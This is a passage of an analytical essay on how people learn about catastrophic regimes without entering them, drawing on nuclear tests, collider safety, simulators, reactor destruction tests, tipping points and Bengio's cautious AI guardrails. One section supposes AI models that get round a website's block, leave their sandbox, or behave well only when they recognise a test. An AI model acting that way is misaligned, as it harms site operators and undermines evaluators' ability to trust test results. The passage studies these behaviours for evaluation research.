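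The first nuclear test was in July 1945 and the report is dated a year later, but physicists had done similar calculations before the test. This is probably the clearest case of people using theory to answer a question they could not have survived answering by entry. Even so, a factor of 1.6 is not large, and the report ends by calling for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

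### Collisions that nature has already made

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Under ordinary physics, the collider couldn't create black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space allowed it to, but the black holes should evaporate almost at once. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) examined what would happen if the collider created black holes that did not evaporate.

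The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider begins with cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. When a proton with an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts hits a proton at rest, the collision is as energetic as one in the collider at its full design energy. Many cosmic rays have more energy than that, and they have not destroyed the Earth.

This reassurance is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and, if it had no electric charge, could pass straight through the Earth. One made by two beams colliding head-on might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The natural experiment therefore differs from the artificial one in the black hole's speed, which affects whether it would stay in the Earth. A volcanic eruption is a similarly imperfect guide to decades of cooling.

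Giddings and Mangano closed the gap by considering denser objects. A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser still, so these stars could stop even the fast black holes. Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow under a range of theories. Under some, it would take longer to harm the Earth than the Sun will last. Under the others, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs or neutron stars that astronomers can see and know to be very old.

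Old white dwarfs are better evidence than the Earth's survival for another reason. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to observe it, so we would find the Earth intact however dangerous such collisions were. But we could survive the destruction of distant white dwarfs and notice that old ones were missing.

Strictly speaking, this argument still depends on entry, because natural processes had entered the regime many times, far away, and left a record. Theory was also needed to show that the record applied to a slow black hole in the Earth. A defender of the thesis could accept all this and say that someone or something must always enter the regime first. But no such record existed for the atmospheric calculation, so this reply doesn't cover every case.

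### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a calculation puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that this is only the risk if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument.

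A second argument can help far more than a better version of the first. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and its flaws are independent, both fail only once in a million cases, and the second term falls to one in ten billion. But independent arguments are hard to find. If both share a premise that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, that premise alone contributes one in a hundred million, ten times the calculated risk. The collider argument does fairly well on this point. It assumes that black holes don't evaporate, so it still holds if the usual reassurance that they do is wrong.

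The weak point of the objection is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most failed proofs that something is safe don't mean that it is deadly. If this chance were also one in a billion, the objection would make no difference. People usually have to estimate it by intuition, and two people who agree on all the physics may still differ by a factor of a thousand.

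In the 10,000-run SafeOpt experiment, about 13% of runs included an unsafe test when the RKHS norm was too low. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of having made an error that large should therefore expect at least 1.3% of runs to fail, which is more than the 1% that the algorithm's guarantee allows.

None of this supports entry, however. Doubt about a safety argument is a reason to look for another argument or to not run the experiment.

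### A grain of truth

The assumptions behind SafeOpt and the atmospheric calculation have to be true, or wrong only in the cautious direction. The theory in *Bandit learning with catastrophes* needs much weaker assumptions. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options and discovers their payoffs by trying them, like someone at a row of slot machines. Here each option can be a complete way of acting, such as a program for driving a car, and a bad program causes a catastrophe only in rare situations.

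Suppose a program fails in one in a million ordinary situations. A tester who draws situations at random needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But the tester may have some idea of what causes failures, such as low sun on a wet road, and can draw from a list of suspect situations instead. Even if 99% of the situations on that list are harmless, about 300 tests are enough for the same chance.

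The theory states the requirement precisely. Let q(s) be the probability that a catastrophe, if one happens, happens in situation s, and let q̂(s) be what the tester believes this probability to be. The belief contains a "grain of truth" if, for some fixed number a,

q̂(s) ≥ q(s)/a

in every situation. With a = 100, the tester may underrate a dangerous situation a hundredfold, but may not ignore it. The tester also has to know how often each situation arises in ordinary use, to correct for having drawn the suspicious ones too often, and at least one of the programs must be free of catastrophic risk.

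The assumption makes rare catastrophes affordable to learn about. Let τ be the chance of catastrophe that would just cancel out one unit of reward. Without the tester's beliefs, the standard bound on the number of tests grows with the square of 1/τ, and with them τ drops out altogether. For τ = 0.000001, a = 100, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the bound falls by a factor of about 80 million. (A sharper analysis might replace the square with simple proportion, which would make the saving much smaller but still large.)

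A related model removes the separate testing phase and lets an adversary choose the situations. At each step the learner either checks, which shows it the risk but earns nothing, or acts, which earns a payoff but shows it nothing. The learner needs estimates of how often to check. These must never be too low, and their total must be too high by at most a constant factor. If so, the number of checks and the lost reward over T steps grow no faster than T^(5/6). As a share of all steps, this bound shrinks, but halving it takes 64 times as many steps.

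Both models assume that the learner can watch a catastrophe without suffering it, because a simulator or a human reviewer judges what the program would have done. Beliefs about where to look can come from past accidents, an understanding of the mechanism, or a "red team" of people whose job is to make the system fail. But it may be very hard to find beliefs with a grain of truth about every program in every situation. If nobody thought of a danger, its q̂ is zero, and no value of a is large enough.

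Testing the Glória railway's brakes only on ordinary trips amounted to giving the cable breaking a probability of zero. A list of a hundred ways the railway could fail would have needed only one entry to cover a broken cable.

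## The view that simulations and stand-ins can replace entry

A railway's engineers can list a broken cable as a possible failure without knowing what the brakes would do if it happened. To find out without letting a car run away, they could use a stand-in, such as a computer model of the hill or a weighted car on a short test slope, or look for signs in ordinary running that the brakes were too weak. Unlike prior knowledge alone, these methods produce new evidence, but it comes from something other than the danger itself.

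### Computer models and their errors

A simulator is a program that calculates what a system will do from laws that its programmers trust. Engineers can snap a simulated cable a thousand times without hurting anyone, and if the same laws hold before and after the break, the results may be very good. Most simulators contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction between wheel and rail. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), call adjusting those numbers until the output fits observations of the real system *calibration*.

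Even a calibrated simulator can be wrong, because its laws leave things out. The gap that remains is the *model discrepancy*, and Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a term of its own:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation, η(x, θ) is the simulator's output for input x with the unknown numbers set to θ, δ(x) is the discrepancy, and ε is measurement error. People often leave δ out, which amounts to assuming the simulator is perfect.

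Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show what then goes wrong, using an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. In the simulator, work is proportional to effort, so y = βx. The real machine loses some work to friction:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort the losses vanish and the machine does 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, so the true value of β is 0.65. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) lists the values that calibration gives when δ is left out. The figure after each ± is one standard deviation.

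| Efforts tested | β from 11 readings | β from 91 readings | β from unlimited readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

Taking more readings makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. With 91 readings between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is more than six standard deviations from the true value. The fit still looks good because the best line is never more than 0.1 away from the real machine over that range, while a single reading seems to have had an error of about 0.25, judging by the uncertainties in the table.

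Outside the range, the line's predictions soon become inaccurate. At an effort of 6 it predicts 3.39 units of work, and the machine does 3. At 20 it predicts 11.3, and the machine does 6.5. The line rises without limit, but the real machine can never do more than 13 units of work.

O'Hagan's other example is closer to a safety problem. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. An engineer who calibrates a simple simulator with 91 early readings, taken between times 0.1 and 1, predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2. Overestimating the peak is a cautious error, but another simulator could just as easily have underestimated it.

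Suppose the engineer now includes δ and models it with a Gaussian process centred on zero, the kind of smooth-curve model SafeOpt uses. For the simple machine, the estimate of β becomes much less certain, and further readings no longer make the engineer surer of a wrong value. Predictions between the tested efforts become good and improve with more data. But far outside the tested range, the data contain no information about δ, so its estimate returns to zero and the prediction comes from the simulator alone. Even a simulator with the true β of 0.65 would then predict 13 units of work at an effort of 20, twice the right answer.

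This happens because no amount of data can identify the right value of β. For any β, some δ makes the two together match the real machine exactly. For example, at an effort of 4 the machine does 2.17 units of work, which fits a β of 0.65 with a loss of 0.43 and also a β of 0.5 with an unexplained gain of 0.17.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only by building realistic prior knowledge into the statistical model, namely that losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort rises. Extrapolating also requires knowing how the losses grow beyond the tested range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". Using a simulator therefore still requires prior knowledge about its errors in conditions where nobody has observed them. Statisticians are still working on the problem, and Myhill (2026), in *Bayesian Model Calibration with Integrated Discrepancy*, compares a new method with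 Kennedy and O'Hagan's on simulations of defects in crystals.

### A simulator with a thousand explosions behind it

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge, without setting one off, whether ageing warheads would still work. In this work, called *stockpile stewardship*, the laboratories take warheads apart to inspect them, compress plutonium in experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and run some of the largest simulations in the world.

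The United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests before it began relying on simulation instead, so its experience does not show that simulation can replace entry, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Physicists at the laboratories trust their programs largely because they can check them against the records of those explosions. The old tests measured δ, the discrepancy between model and reality in Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula, inside the dangerous regime, so much of what the programs do is closer to interpolation than to extrapolation. Simulation could hardly have replaced the first few hundred tests, though using it in place of further ones is a real achievement.

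Even this record becomes less useful with time. Plutonium decays and replacement parts are never quite the same as the originals, so the warheads gradually become different from those the country tested. A completely new design would differ even more. Nobody could have collected such a record for a danger like the ignition of the atmosphere.

### Blowing up a small reactor

Another kind of stand-in is a small version of the disaster, staged where it does little harm. On 22 July 1954, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory deliberately destroyed an experimental reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert. They ran it from a trailer half a mile away, after delaying the test by a day because of unfavorable wind. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory (2024), Argonne's director, Walter Zinn, justified the plan on the grounds that the worst he could imagine was having to close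 the immediate site for some weeks. Without such experiments, according to the history, the hazards of reactors would have remained "speculation, not knowledge".

Water cooled the fuel in BORAX-I and slowed the neutrons that kept the chain reaction going. If the power surged, some of the water would boil, the steam would push the rest out of the core, and the reaction would die down by itself. In 1953 the engineers had tested this by suddenly ejecting a control rod, adding a little more to the reaction each time and taking only steps that earlier results suggested were safe. One of the more violent tests bent the fuel plates, and after that even fairly mild ones deformed the core. The engineers could not approach destruction gradually, so the final test had to go far beyond the earlier ones in a single step.

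Dietrich (1955), in *Experimental Investigation of the Self-Limitation of Power During Reactivity Transients*, explains how the experimenters chose the size of the test. They judged that a test that just began to melt the fuel would be the most informative, and extrapolated from the few relevant results of 1953 to work out the size needed. In the table, the *period* is the time the power takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

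| | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 2.0 to 2.5 milliseconds | 2.6 milliseconds |
| Energy released | about 80 megajoules | about 135 megajoules |
| Fuel melted | about 4% of the plates | most of the core |

The power rose slightly more slowly than planned, but the reactor released about 70% more energy than predicted. The explosion burst the steel tank, threw a one-tonne control mechanism about nine metres into the air and scattered pieces of fuel 60 to 90 metres away. Nobody at the control point received a significant dose of radiation. Zinn's forecast was a little optimistic, since contamination made further experiments at the site impractical. The engineers did salvage the control mechanism and used it on the next reactor.

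Extrapolating from the milder tests worked better for peak power than for energy. A curve through those tests gives a peak power of 14 gigawatts for a period of 2.6 milliseconds, and the measured peak was between 13 and 20 gigawatts. The extrapolated energy was off by a factor of 1.7. Dietrich later found that the energies of the mild tests and the final one lie roughly on one line if 4 megajoules are first subtracted from each, but he admitted that the size of this correction was somewhat arbitrary. Such a line is also easier to find once the final result is known.

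No earlier test had come near the violence of the explosion, so there was nothing to extrapolate from. The tank's design pressure was about 8.5 atmospheres, and the peak pressure was at least 400 and probably more than 680. Dietrich thought the results were perhaps more informative than if the prediction had been right. But the instruments recorded only part of the explosion. Both thermometers on the fuel plates in the core failed before the power peaked, and the pressure gauge's record stopped at about 14 atmospheres. An engineer worked out the peak pressure from a dent in the gauge's diaphragm.

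Dietrich could not tell whether the explosion was only steam or whether molten aluminium had also reacted with the water. Engineers at the same Idaho site destroyed another small reactor, SPERT I, in 1962, this time moving in steps to look for the threshold. *Report of the SPERT I Destructive Test Program* (Miller, Sola and McCardell, 1964) records that tests with periods of 5.0 and 4.6 milliseconds melted up to about 3% of the core, and that the pressures agreed with extrapolations from milder tests. In the next test, with a period of 3.2 milliseconds, the power rose and fell much as expected, releasing 31 megajoules. About 15 milliseconds after the power peaked, a pressure pulse demolished the core.

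No earlier SPERT I test had produced a pulse like this one, and Miller and colleagues conclude that it was in that sense not predictable. The engineers had known that a threshold might exist, partly because BORAX-I had exploded at 2.6 milliseconds, but the two tests that melted some fuel did not show where it was. This is good evidence for the thesis, because the engineers had taken a careful series of measurements right up to the danger, and these had fitted their curves.

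SPERT I also shows that a more destructive test is not necessarily more informative. Its explosion came after the power had already died down, so Miller and colleagues could rule out a failure of the reactor's self-limiting behaviour as the cause. They estimated that aluminium reacting with water had released about 4 megajoules, and argued that this reaction probably followed a steam explosion that had scattered the molten fuel. BORAX-I released over four times as much energy, but these events could not be separated in its records.

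Extrapolation is sometimes accurate. According to Time's *Nuclear Energy Destruction on Jackass Flats*, a scientist on the project said that the deliberate destruction of a Kiwi nuclear rocket reactor matched Los Alamos calculations almost exactly.

### From a small reactor to a larger one

French designers made the figure from BORAX-I a standard, and for decades they assumed that an accident of this kind in a research reactor would release at most 135 megajoules. *Consideration of BORAX-type reactivity accidents applied to research reactors* (2011), from IRSN, France's nuclear safety institute, finds no data to support that limit. Nothing in the physics made 135 megajoules a maximum. It was the result of one particular test, in which the engineers in Idaho had aimed for 80 megajoules. If they had aimed higher, they would most likely have got more than 135.

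In two older French reactors, 135 megajoules was enough to melt the whole core. In the newer Jules Horowitz reactor, which holds more fuel, the same energy would melt only half. The damage also depends on the surroundings. An explosives expert who visited BORAX-I estimated that 6 to 17 pounds of TNT would have done comparable damage to the tanks, although the nuclear energy equaled about 70 pounds. So roughly a tenth to a quarter of the energy had turned into blast. IRSN calls it highly questionable to apply such fractions to a reactor in an open pool, where the water can move differently, and recommends separate tests on mock-ups.

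The fuel also makes a difference. BORAX-I used highly enriched uranium. Less enriched uranium absorbs more neutrons as it heats up, and this Doppler effect helps to stop a surge. *Self-Limiting Power Excursion Tests of a Water-Moderated Low-Enrichment UO2 Core* reports the effect in later SPERT I tests. Before destroying a core of that type, engineers prepared a separate programme with its own extrapolations and hazard analysis, set out in Phillips Petroleum's *SPERT I Low-Enrichment Oxide Core Destructive Test Program Safety Analysis Report*. Apparently they did not think the earlier explosions had settled how this type of core would behave. IRSN also advises care in applying the results to power reactors.

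The discovery that metal fuel of this type can melt and explode in water did carry over, and French designers have planned for it ever since. But knowing about the danger didn't prevent it from recurring. In January 1961, more than six years after BORAX-I, a similar explosion killed three men at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho. According to IRSN, the most widely accepted explanation is that one of them tried to free a stuck control rod by hand and pulled it out too far.

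### Warning signals before a tipping point

If a system gives warning before it fails, people may not need even a small disaster to learn from. Many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses this effect, usually called *critical slowing down*. For example, a lake's managers might notice that the algae now take weeks to settle after a storm, when they used to take days.

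The simplest model has a state x that drifts at the rate

dx/dt = −(x² + m)

where m is some slowly rising pressure, such as fertiliser, on a scale that puts the tipping point at m = 0. While m is negative, there are two places where the drift is zero. At x = √(−m) the state is stable, because the drift pushes it back from either side. At x = −√(−m) it is unstable, and anything below that point falls away for good. As m rises to 0, the two points meet and disappear.

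Let u be a small distance from the stable state. Putting x = √(−m) + u into the equation gives

du/dt = −2√(−m) u − u²

and for small u the last term hardly matters. A disturbance therefore dies away at the rate k = 2√(−m), which falls to zero as m does. Now suppose that random shocks add σ² to the variance of x in each unit of time. Recovery removes variance at a rate of 2k times the variance, so the two balance when

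variance = σ² / 2k = σ² / (4√(−m))

The variance thus grows as 1/√(−m), and watching the fluctuations tells the managers something about m without crossing zero.

| m | Recovery time (1/k) | Variance, relative to m = −1 | Distance from the stable to the unstable point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 |

Unfortunately, most of the increase in variance comes at the end. When m has gone three quarters of the way from −1 to the tipping point, the variance has only doubled. It reaches ten times its original value after 99% of the way. If σ is 0.05, the typical fluctuation is then 0.08 and the unstable point is only 0.2 below, so an unlucky run of shocks could push the state past it before m gets any higher.

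Slow recovery also makes the variance harder to measure, because successive readings resemble each other. For a record of length T, the relative error of the measured variance is about √(2/kT). Measuring it to within 20% takes 25 units of time at m = −1 and 250 units at m = −0.01. The managers therefore have to stay longer near the danger, where the signal is strongest, to measure it equally well.

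### Why the warning may come too late

In *Predicting tipping points*, Lohmann (2026) argues that these signals may not work for the climate, where several researchers have reported them. The best-known case he questions is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Fang and colleagues cite a study that found rising variance in temperature and salinity records from 1900 to 2020, and they take this rise as a warning that the circulation's collapse could be near.

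The formula for the variance assumes that m changes slowly enough for the state to keep up. Lohmann runs the same equation with m rising from −1 to 1 in 15 units of time, passing zero at 7.5. In 10,000 simulated runs with σ = 0.05, the variance across runs rises sharply only long after m has passed zero. Real observers have only one lake or one ocean, so they must estimate the variance from a stretch of its recent past, after removing the underlying trend. This gives a much weaker signal in Lohmann's simulations. He thinks the example is relevant because greenhouse gases are changing faster than many parts of the climate can follow.

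A late warning can still be useful, because the state takes time to fall after m passes zero and may recover if people bring m back down quickly enough. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about coral reefs, where quick action could rescue a system that has in effect already tipped. But it also notes that many proposed warning methods need longer and better records than ecologists have.

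Some systems tip without this kind of warning. A large shock can push the state past the unstable point while m is still well below zero. In other systems, a rapid change in m can leave the state on the wrong side of the boundary, even if a slow change of the same size would have been harmless. Fang and colleagues accept that the theory of critical slowing down does not hold in either case. Lohmann adds that in chaotic systems, two nearly identical simulations can produce the same warnings even though only one tips.

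Observers may also watch the wrong variable. In several models, the volume of water that the Atlantic circulation carries, a seemingly obvious choice, shows no warning before a collapse. Researchers who searched one simulated collapse for rising variability found that it rose in about as many regions as it fell. Anyone who checks enough variables will find some whose variability rises, so a rise in one is weak evidence unless there was a reason to pick that variable beforehand.

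Lohmann describes the remaining difficulty as a "catch-22". Warning signals are attractive because they are generic, so people could use them without a realistic model of the system. But even if researchers find a signal in real data and confirm that it comes from critical slowing down, they can't predict from it what will happen next, because it is generic. The Greenland ice sheet, for example, might collapse completely, or it might lose only its northern or southern part, as can happen in simulations. To find out which, they need the kind of detailed model that the signal was supposed to replace. If they can't confirm the cause, they can try another variable, which weakens the statistics, or check the signal against models, which means they need realistic models again.

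Starting from a model isn't much easier. Researchers can identify the right variable in a simulation, but there may be no long record of it in the real world, and the real system may depend on a different variable. Lohmann says he is being deliberately pessimistic. He still thinks a warning signal can count as one line of evidence if it agrees with a realistic model and with the physics of the suspected mechanism. That seems fair, and the catch-22 is weaker where people have watched many similar systems tip. A biologist can collapse a hundred small populations in the laboratory to learn what the signal usually precedes, but nobody can run that kind of experiment on the Atlantic.

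### Testing an AI system that may notice the test

Unlike uranium, an AI system may behave differently when it is part of an experiment. Developers who want to know how a model would act with access to real computers usually test it first in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. A more realistic sandbox makes the test more informative, but the easiest way to make a sandbox realistic is to connect it to the real world.

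Suppose a developer connects a test to the live internet and asks a model to collect public records from several websites. One site blocks automated visitors, and the model works around the restriction instead of stopping. Nobody intended this, but the site's operators now have to deal with a real intrusion.

In that case a test meant to stand in for real use has itself done some harm. The developer has also learned from it what the model does when it meets a restriction on a real site, which a closed test might have missed. If the developer then cuts off live access, later tests will be safer but will have to imitate the internet or do without it. An imitation has its own model discrepancy. Pages may fail to load, invented companies may have no history, and nobody may reply to a message.

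A model might use flaws in a simulation to work out that it is being tested. For example, an older model might leave the permitted area of its sandbox in 40 of 100 scenarios and a newer one in only three, but the newer model might also remark far more often that the situation looks like a test.

The improvement would have at least two possible explanations. The newer model may be better behaved everywhere, or only when it suspects a test. Both explanations predict good behaviour in any test the model recognises, so researchers can't use those tests to distinguish between them. The results also don't show that the second explanation is true, because a model can remark that a situation looks artificial and still do what it would have done otherwise.

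When a model suspects it is being tested, the developer can lose much of the evidence from the test. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test scenarios and every scenario counts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour in such situations is below 0.3%. But if the model was suspicious in 96% of them, and the developer wants to know how it acts when it isn't, only 40 scenarios count and the limit rises to about 7%. Those 40 may also be the least tempting, since a scenario with an obvious temptation is probably the easiest to recognise as a test.

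Developers can make the imitation better, for example with recorded copies of real websites, though a recording can't respond properly to an action that nobody took when it was made. They can also watch the model in ordinary use, with monitors and narrow permissions to limit the damage. Like BORAX-I, this is contained entry, and it requires no imitation. But it shows how the model behaves when it has little power, so developers have to extrapolate to how it would behave with a great deal.

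## The view that a cautious decision-maker need not find out

A walker who doesn't trust the ice on a lake can go around by the shore. She never learns whether the ice would have held, but she doesn't need to, because the shore path also gets her home. Similarly, an engineer whose cable might break at 30% or at 90% of its rated maximum doesn't need to find out which if loads below 20% are enough for the job.

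Calculations and stand-ins let people learn about a dangerous regime without entering it. The cautious view is that people can often do without that knowledge, because seeing that an action might be disastrous takes much less evidence than working out what it would do. The engineers at SPERT I could not predict the pressure pulse that destroyed their reactor, but they knew they might cross some threshold. That would have been reason enough to stop if they had wanted to keep the reactor.

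### Rejecting what any plausible hypothesis forbids

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio turns this idea into a rule for AI systems. A system should keep every hypothesis consistent with its data, and reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, the system will reject the action without knowing which hypothesis is true.

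Bengio suggests representing hypotheses as computer programs that explain the data, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of length. Ordinary training methods tend to find one hypothesis that fits the data and ignore the others, which can make a system confidently wrong. Even with unlimited observation, several causal hypotheses may still fit the data, as three did with the lake records. In one of the three, phosphorus feeds the algae. If a bloom would be a major harm, a manager who follows the rule adds no phosphorus and doesn't need to find out which hypothesis is correct.

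Hypotheses are plausible to different degrees, and they predict harm with different probabilities. Bengio's test therefore looks for a hypothesis h for which

P(h | D) × P(harm | h, a) > threshold

where D is the data and a is the proposed action. If there is one, the system rejects the action. For example, say an engineer wants to raise the load on a cable and has three hypotheses about its condition.

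| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Chance of a break at the new load | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound cable | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Worn strands | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0024 |
| Hidden flaw in a fitting | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

Under the most probable hypothesis, the risk is 0.1%. The weighted average over all three hypotheses, which is the sum of the last column, is about 1.5%. An engineer who accepts risks of up to 5% would go ahead on either figure. But under Bengio's test with a threshold of 0.01, the hidden flaw is enough to reject the new load, although it is only 2% likely.

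The threshold also determines which hypotheses the engineer can ignore. The product is never larger than the hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that is less than 1% likely can't block any action at this threshold, however deadly the action would be if the hypothesis were true.

### A bound on the true risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that rules of this kind can bound the true risk. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. The majority may outvote that member, but the committee's most pessimistic estimate of harm can't be lower than hers. The difficulty is deciding which theories should be represented on the committee.

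The simpler theorem picks the hypothesis with the largest product of probability and predicted chance of harm, and uses that chance as the estimate of risk. In the cable example, this is the hidden flaw, so the estimate is 60%. With enough data, the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. This is because the true hypothesis eventually becomes the most probable one, and another hypothesis can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

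The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior above zero, that the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, and that no two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the data. The last assumption excludes the central difficulty with safe data, since the hypothesis that the cable breaks at 30% and the hypothesis that it breaks at 90% predict the same safe record. The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough.

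A more general theorem drops the assumptions about independence and distinct predictions. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The estimate of risk is the highest chance of harm that any of the remaining hypotheses predicts. If

α < δ × (prior of the true hypothesis)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true risk, at any time or for any action.

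The reason is that data seldom greatly lower the probability of the true hypothesis. One divided by that probability does not rise on average as data come in. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to make money by holding. The chance that such a stock ever reaches twenty times its starting price is at most 5%, so the chance that the true hypothesis's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its prior value is also at most 5%.

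Suppose the engineer gave each of the three hypotheses a prior of at least 0.1 and wants a 95% guarantee. Then α must be below 0.005, so the engineer keeps considering the hidden-flaw hypothesis. This makes the bound on the risk 60%, and the engineer rejects the load. At α = 0.05, the engineer would drop that hypothesis and the bound would fall to 3%. The engineer would accept the load, but without the 95% guarantee.

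Bengio and colleagues tried these rules in a simulation with ten slot machines that explode if they pay out too much, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. There were 1,024 equally likely rules for the payouts, and each of 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 plays. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every play, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few plays, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. A 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005, which would make the guardrail very cautious.

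Even a guardrail that used the true payout rule allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per play. At that risk, the chance of surviving 25 plays is 7%. The risk limit for each action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept.

### What a Scientist AI would do about experiments

Bengio's rule is part of the thinking behind the Scientist AI, a design that he and colleagues are developing at LawZero. Its core is a predictor that estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. One proposed use is as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking actions whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

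The Scientist AI proposed in February 2025 would also help to choose experiments. It would assign probabilities to theories that explain the existing data. A second neural network would then propose experiments at random, favouring those with a high expected information gain. To train this network, the system would repeatedly pick an experiment and a theory, and draw a result that the theory predicts. People would carry out or simulate the proposed experiments and add the results to the data. The Scientist AI would also act as a guardrail, screening out any of its own proposals that were dangerous or unethical.

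In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from March 2026, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the system differently. They accept that scientifically illuminating experiments can be harmful, but write that the system performs no experiments and has no desire for new understanding. If theories A and B fit all past observations equally well, the system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over them.

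The two descriptions are compatible if the second applies only to the predictor. Suppose a certain test will turn a liquid red if A is true and won't if B is true. The predictor gives red a probability of 50%, and anyone can calculate from its estimates that the expected information gain from the test is one bit. The predictor can supply these estimates without any tendency to bring the test about.

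The network that proposes experiments does favour some over others. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts whatever agency the system needs into separate code around the predictor. Developers can inspect this code and the predictor can check it, and an experiment generator could go there. Fornasiere and colleagues also write that users have no way to give the system a drive to resolve uncertainty. This seems too strong for the system as a whole, since a user who connects the predictor to an experiment generator and a laboratory has supplied that drive.

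Averaging is also less cautious than Bengio's original rule. In the cable example, the average risk of 1.5% was acceptable, but the original rule would reject the load because of the possible hidden flaw alone. The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the predictor's overall probability of harm with the probability of harm if the system abstains, measuring the difference in log odds. Raising a risk from 0.1% to 1.5%, for example, multiplies the odds of harm by about 15.

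This comparison is sensible because doing nothing can be dangerous too. If a patient has a 50% chance of dying without an operation and a 40% chance with it, a rule based only on the 40% would forbid the operation. But the comparison requires a good estimate of the risk of abstaining. If the Glória's operators had turned down every change to the railway, they would have kept running it with the same weak brakes.

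### When the guardrail judges the experiment

Screening works well when rival theories predict different results for a harmless test. If an engineer's cable could be either of two kinds, and these should stretch by clearly different amounts under a light load, the guardrail can reject the test that might break the cable and allow the one that measures its stretch. The engineer then safely learns which kind it is.

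This approach works less well when only the disaster itself would distinguish the theories. In a test of a fixed threshold, a guardrail that allows a 1% risk of disaster limits the expected information gain to 0.08 bits, and one that allows 0.1% limits it to about 0.01 bits.

The guardrail also has to calculate that risk from the theories in dispute. Suppose a test is harmless if theory A is true but will destroy the plant if theory B is true. If the theories are equally likely, the guardrail calculates a 50% risk and rejects the test. If only this test can distinguish them, the guardrail will keep rejecting it, even if A is true. But if the system initially assigns odds of a million to one against B, the guardrail will approve the test, even if B is true. The guardrail therefore has to use a possibly mistaken probability to decide whether to allow the test that would correct it.

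### Learning from a mentor

Another cautious policy is to copy someone who already knows how to stay safe. Cohen and colleagues showed that an agent guaranteed to become optimal must try everything, then designed Mentee to aim only to do as well as its mentor.

Mentee assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and to the policies its mentor might follow. At each step it calculates how much information it expects to gain by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps, and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Like Inq, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

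Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof assumes that the mentor's true policy is among those Mentee considers, and that Mentee doesn't become ever more farsighted. In their grid experiment, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor.

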